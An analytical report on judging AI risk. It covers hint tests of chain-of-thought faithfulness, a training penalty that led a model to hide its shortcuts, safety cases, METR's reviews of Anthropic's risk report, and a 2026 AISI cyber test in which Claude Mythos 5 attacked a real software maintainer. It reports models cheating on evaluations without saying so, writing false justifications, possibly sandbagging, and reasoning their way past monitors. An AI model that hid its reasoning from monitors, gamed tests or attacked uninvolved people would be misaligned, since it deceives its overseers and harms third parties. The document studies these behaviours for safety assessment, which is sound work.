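Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, when they showed that a biasing feature in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Reasoning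 that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the Anthropic team rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. Someone reading such an argument would see a mistake in biology or law, but no sign that the reward had led the model to that answer.

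### Results from newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They had little to do with model size but differed greatly by type of hint.

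| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

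In their written reasoning, the models acknowledged apparent rule-breaking more often than social pressure. An assessor who reads that reasoning is therefore more likely to learn that a model used a stolen answer key than that it deferred to a supposed expert, though deference could do more harm in a medical assistant.

Faithfulness rates are comparable only when the hints and the judge are the same, so the higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% instead of 39%, but the new hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the provider may have updated the model. The method of judging also changed the results within the study. One method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other first searched for telltale phrases and counted any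 match. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% by the first method, ranking seventh, and 98.9% by the second, ranking first.

An assessor who sees only the final answers shown to users will miss most acknowledgements. A rough keyword count found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

A faithfulness rate also leaves out how easily hints sway a model. Suppose hints change 40 of one model's 100 answers, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those cases. Hints change only 10 of a second model's answers, and its reasoning mentions the hint in five. The first model has the higher faithfulness rate, 75% against 50%, but twice as many unexplained changes. Testers should therefore report how often hints change a model's answers alongside its faithfulness rate. As in a perturbation test, they should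 also repeat some questions unchanged, because an answer can switch by chance, and reasoning that leaves out the hint is then not unfaithful.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training models to write better reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of their behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working.

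But the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid a penalty on text about shortcuts by taking fewer of them or by mentioning them less. Training reinforces both, and mentioning them less is often easier because the model keeps the reward that the shortcuts earn.

The rise in the silent share doesn't by itself prove that shortcuts remained common. Suppose the model first took 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silently, and then gave up 70 of those it used to mention. Of the 30 left, 11 would be silent, or 37%. The silent share would have risen as much as it did at Google, even though the model took far fewer shortcuts.

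Evidence from the solutions rules this out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's full safety report, which found that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased in the same proportion, the original 100 became 126. The model would have left about 46 unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% measures how often related words appeared, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

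In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Thezvi thinks developers have not yet applied enough direct pressure to damage monitoring seriously, but that indirect pressure may be contributing to its decline. An assessor should ask the developer whether any reward, penalty or filter in training depended on the reasoning text. If so, a fall in the misconduct a model admits in its reasoning is reassuring only if its actions improved as well.

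### Informative without being complete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh because it counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the process accurately.

The researchers began with small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. In the failed cases, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

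A hint can also influence a model's answer through its written reasoning. If the hint favours option B, the model may write arguments for B, which may then lead it to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning which didn't mention a hint could still carry part of the hint's influence. Checking such arguments for errors won't show a reader why the model argued for B.

Asking for more than one explanation sometimes helps. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markers. Resampling is useful to an assessor who can rerun a prompt, but someone supervising an agent at work has only the reasoning from that run. If that reasoning leaves out the decisive factor, whether it was unfaithful or just incomplete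 makes no practical difference to the supervisor.

Monitorability, the degree to which others can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing, is a more useful property for supervision than faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that most practical purposes don't require proof of faithfulness. In its tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. An earlier OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by the more capable o3-mini when it read o3-mini's reasoning.

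Assessors have most reason to rely on a model's written reasoning when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can follow a hint to option B in a single step, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. To plan a long operation, however, it may have to write down intermediate results so that it can use them later. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that found reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Hint tests may therefore underestimate how much an assessor can learn from the reasoning behind a difficult plan.

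AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, including this dependence on written steps.

### What an assessor may infer

Incriminating reasoning is usually strong evidence of misconduct. If a model writes that it will read the answer key and then opens the file, an innocent explanation would have to account for both the text and the action. Training also tends to reward reasoning that looks acceptable, so a model is unlikely to admit misconduct just because training rewarded such admissions. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, expressed the personal view in May 2026 that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, for example by reading their reasoning.

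A model's written reasoning still isn't proof. A model may describe a shortcut in order to reject it, and some models in the sandbagging experiments wrote that they would underperform and then produced correct code. An assessor should first check whether the model was considering the action or had decided on it, then whether it took it. If it didn't, the text may still be a reason to investigate the model's propensities, but the text should not count as an instance of the harm.

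Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because a model can misbehave without writing about it. AISI looked for cheating in 475 cyber test runs by each of five leading models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports detected cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which AISI treats as lower bounds. The models often didn't write about the cheating in their reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated, and others considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

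Google's figures show how much the silent share matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a shortcut, and the reasoning in the other 900 is clean. If 11.2% of shortcuts are silent, about 1.2% of the runs with clean reasoning contain one. If 36.4% are silent, the figure is 3.9%. The reasoning looks equally clean in both cases, but it is about three times as likely to hide a shortcut in the second. For most models, nobody knows the silent share, so an assessor can't make this calculation and shouldn't assume the result would be small.

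A model's written reasoning can mislead readers by offering an innocent explanation. AISI studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and found signs of what it calls motivated reasoning. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model justified continuing by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably produce mistakes in both directions, but AISI found none in the other direction. This suggests that the model arrived at its explanation to justify what it was already doing.

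Automated readers can have similar trouble. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not report how many records it used or why the monitor did worse, and the result conflicts with the studies in which reasoning helped. One possible cause is that models from the same family share blind spots. A sensible precaution is to judge the actions first, without the reasoning, and then use the reasoning only to increase suspicion.

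The absence of incriminating reasoning is some evidence that a model did nothing wrong if three conditions hold. The harmful act must be too complicated for the model to carry out without writing down its steps, the monitor's detection rate must have been measured on planted cases, and training must not have penalised the model for what it wrote. A sabotage plan spread over several days might meet the first condition. Deleting a failing software test takes a single command, so the absence of incriminating reasoning is almost no evidence that an agent had a good reason to do it.

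## Combining the evidence into a judgement of risk

A clean transcript, a low score on a test of dangerous skills and a probe that finds nothing are each weak evidence that a model is safe. Even together they often don't make a strong case, because one flaw can undermine several pieces of evidence at once.

### How the weaknesses combine

Nobody can read a model's abilities and aims from its weights, so the main evidence about them is its behaviour, which changes with conditions. If weak elicitation also leaves an ability hidden until a user builds a better scaffold, the developer will not have tested its safeguards against that ability.

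According to Business Standard, Anthropic worries that a model able to recognise a test and deceive its testers could lower its score on purpose, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. If the developer did relax its monitoring because of the low score, it would be less likely to notice the model's next failure.

The table shows how each weakness can contribute to four harms. Loss of control means AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

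| Harm | Tests miss an ability | Behaviour fails or changes | Nobody can read the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | A low token cap hides attacks that a patient group could afford | A model refuses a request, then complies when someone rewords it | A hacking skill that training seemed to remove may only be hidden |
| Biological misuse | Refusals make a knowledgeable model look ignorant | One harmful answer gets through after thousands of attempts | No check can confirm that dangerous knowledge is gone |
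| Wrong medical advice | Rarely matters, because the usual error is to expect too much of the model | Slang or a new disease changes the advice | A shortcut goes unnoticed until the model moves to another hospital |
| Loss of control | A model hides its skill at sabotage | A model behaves well in tests and differently at work | Nobody can rule out a hidden aim |

An assessor should weigh these weaknesses differently for each harm. For biological misuse, a single successful attempt could be catastrophic, so a developer may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this choice in a reply quoted by thezvi. He says that tests of how much the models help with biological tasks gave concerning results, and that the resulting filters are so strict that biologists joke about them.

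The same policy would be harmful in a medical assistant. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It could do well on a test that counts refusals and still fail people in a crisis. A model may also respond well to a user's first message but badly by the fifth, which a single-question test would miss.

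### How much a negative test should reassure

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, perhaps based on earlier models' scores and specialists' opinions. A test then does not find the ability. Assume that the test never reports an ability the model lacks, which is close to true if someone has read the successful transcripts and ruled out cheating.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position, of which 300 have the ability. If the test misses a real ability 20% of the time, it detects 240 and misses 60. The other 700 also test negative, so 60 of the 760 models with a negative result have the ability, or about 8%. If the test misses half of real abilities, the result is 150 out of 850, or about 18%. In general, with a starting probability p and a miss rate m,

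chance of the ability after a negative test = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

More tests help a great deal if they fail for unrelated reasons. Three tests with independent miss rates of 20% would all miss a real ability only 0.8% of the time. They would miss about 2 of the 300 models that have the ability, and the chance that a model has it despite three negative results would fall to 0.3%. But if all three tests share an elicitation flaw, such as a faulty scaffold, they miss the same 60 models and the chance stays near 8%.

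Real tests usually share some flaws. Suppose 15 of the 60 missed models escape every test because of a shared flaw, and the tests miss the others independently. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Evidence, all negative | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test | 30% |
| One test that misses 50% | 17.6% |
| One test that misses 20% | 7.9% |
| Three such tests, all misses shared | 7.9% |
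| Three such tests, a quarter of misses shared | 2.3% |
| Three such tests, no misses shared | 0.3% |

Even when only a quarter of the misses are shared, the remaining chance is more than six times as high as with independent tests. A hundred more tests with the same flaw couldn't bring it below 2.1%. An assessor would learn more from one test by another team that used fine-tuning, a different scaffold and a larger budget.

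The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. After one negative test with a 20% miss rate, a starting estimate of 10% falls to about 2%, while one of 60% falls only to 23%. Two careful people can therefore see the same test result and disagree about the model, so an assessment should give the starting estimate and the reasons for it.

Testers who estimate these miss rates using models with planted abilities should also record which abilities every test misses, because each test's average miss rate doesn't show how often the tests miss the same abilities.

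### Safety cases and their three main arguments

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is low enough to accept. The argument starts with a claim about the system, divides that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can find the weakest step. AISI announced work on safety cases for future models in August 2024. It later published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities, and an example safety case based on safeguards against misuse.

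The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. The elicitation gap undermines this argument, since a low score may reflect poor testing or sandbagging. A better scaffold can also invalidate it for the same model, and the developer has to make it again for each new model.

Another argument is that safeguards, such as filters, monitors and limits on what an agent can reach, would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. Unreliable behaviour undermines this argument, because a filter or monitor that works on familiar inputs may fail when an attacker tries something new. Safeguards can also fail because of how they are configured. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that an internal setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for 11 months on platforms where contractors rated its models' answers, stopping both the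 blocking and the logging of alerts.

About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms, for almost 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search these exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate attack exercises, and human reviewers found no clear misuse in those 62. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because similar problems might exist elsewhere. A safety case therefore needs evidence that a filter is running as well as that it works. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests while running but is off for 5% of them, it misses about 6%, and testing the filter alone would not show that it was sometimes off.

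The remaining argument is that the model is inclined to behave well even when it could do harm and nothing would stop it. Evaluation awareness undermines the behavioural evidence for this, and researchers cannot check the model's aims directly because its internals are opaque.

Anthropic's August report uses all three arguments in its section on misalignment. One of its claims is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model in all situations is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. Based on each of these alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from the combination is reasonable only if each kind of evidence would fail for a different reason. If earlier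 models passed their assessments partly by recognising that they were being tested, the evidence from experience and from the new assessment would share a flaw.

The three main arguments can depend on one another too. Suppose an assessor estimates an 8% chance that a model can carry out covert sabotage, a 10% chance that it is inclined to, and a 20% chance that the monitors would miss it. Multiplying these gives 0.16%. But a model with that skill would be better at passing alignment tests and evading monitors. If the last two probabilities are 30% and 60% for models that have the skill, the result is about 1.4%, nine times as high. Anthropic similarly considers harm from known or situation-dependent misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be.

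### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

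They were much more critical of the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

A reader can consistently accept a developer's conclusion that the risk is low and reject much of the argument for it. Suppose a reader begins with a 30% chance that the risk is higher than the developer believes, and thinks the developer would publish an equally reassuring report in 70% of those cases and in all the others. Reading the report should lower the 30% only to about 23%. The reader could still consider the risk low, but mostly for reasons that the report did not supply.

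Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the claims but had little opportunity to discover evidence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

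METR had much fuller access for its next review, which covered the danger that models might automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

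Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many internal messages and documents and asked it to review the misalignment section. According to Clubic, after a 24-minute review the model called the section honest and broadly accurate, but objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. The praise is weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have reason to offer it. The criticism is more useful because people can check it against the company's records.

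If a model is judged safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that judgement needs to be reassessed with every advance, such as the stronger covert capabilities that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.2. As this argument weakened, the judgement would have to rely more on the other two arguments, which METR had found less convincing.

### What happened in AISI's July 2026 test

In July 2026, while AISI was testing models' hacking skills, some models acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5.

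In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The model's claim that its targets were simulated might have been an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access. The model was continuing from a summary of earlier work, and they added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model carry on with the task, and in others they asked it directly about the situation.

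Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

An assessor who had only interviewed the model would have been badly misled about its propensities. The model could identify the harm when asked, but did not reliably act on this knowledge during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, though they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

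Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The size of this mismatch between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were plainly bad. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although it was 2026. Such reasoning can also make monitoring less effective. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made its actions appear acceptable.

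To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an uninvolved party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, with a caveat for each figure.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What affects the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Wrote about a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs |
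| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Wrote that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Reached its limit on text before the end of 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Wrote that its tools' results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Usually stopped because an attack was harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
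| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Usually stopped because of practical obstacles |

The incident was clearly not a fluke, but the low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its score is better evidence of inability than of good inclinations. OpenAI's more capable models then scored 7% and 32%, which is what we would expect if obstacles had held GPT-5.5 back.

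Opus 5.5 usually gave scope or harm as its reason for stopping, which is more encouraging. However, AISI could not tell how much of the improvement in newer Claude models came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Longer runs might also have given Opus 4.8 time to go further, so its 8% figure may be too low. A single table of results can thus reflect an elicitation gap, evaluation awareness and behaviour that nobody can explain from the models' internals.

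As with the Hugging Face incident, assessors can't dismiss misconduct just because a model's output describes its environment as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such statements sometimes appear in real use too, and that OpenAI reported them at a rate of 0.76% in its internal traffic.

### Whether safety depends on the model or its context

According to The Record, AISI accepts that its "evaluation design choices" enabled the behaviour "to some degree", although it had not anticipated the severity. Cyber Daily reports that errors in the set-up left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

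These details fit a general objection to judging a model in isolation. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model that writes a persuasive message has no way to determine whether the sender will attach something harmful, because the same text could serve an honest marketing campaign. Making the model refuse would block many legitimate requests, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers.

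The objection is convincing when the model's output is ordinary and the user's purpose makes it dangerous. It also applies to medical advice, since a mistaken answer that does no damage when a doctor checks it may kill a patient who acts on it alone. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases. Even for biological misuse, Anthropic's contractors and customers had access to the same models under very different protections.

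But AISI's results show that the model matters as well. In the 100 scenarios, models facing similar temptations tried to deliver malicious code in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Even allowing for evaluation awareness, it is hard to attribute all of that difference to context. Context did affect one model's behaviour in the replays, where adding an explicit prohibition to the 16 clarifications reduced Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3.

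By testing a model on its own, evaluators can estimate what someone could do with it after removing the safeguards, which matters most when the weights are public or stolen. They can also compare models under the same conditions and warn many companies at once about a flaw that their products would share. They can't determine from these tests alone how much harm a particular product will do, because that also depends on its permissions, its users and the defences around it.

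A developer's assessment of a model is most useful to an organisation doing its own assessment when it states precisely the conditions it covers. For example, a developer might report that a model stayed within its task when it had no internet access and a person approved every outgoing message. A hospital that wants to let the model contact patients without approval would then know that the developer's evidence doesn't cover its plan.

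Agents make the division less clear. A person who asks a model for an email decides where to send it, but an agent can choose its own targets and tools. AISI had specified a target inside a simulated network, and Mythos 5 went outside that network and involved a stranger. An agent's context includes everything it can reach, so an assessor should consider its actual permissions as well as the task its operator intended.
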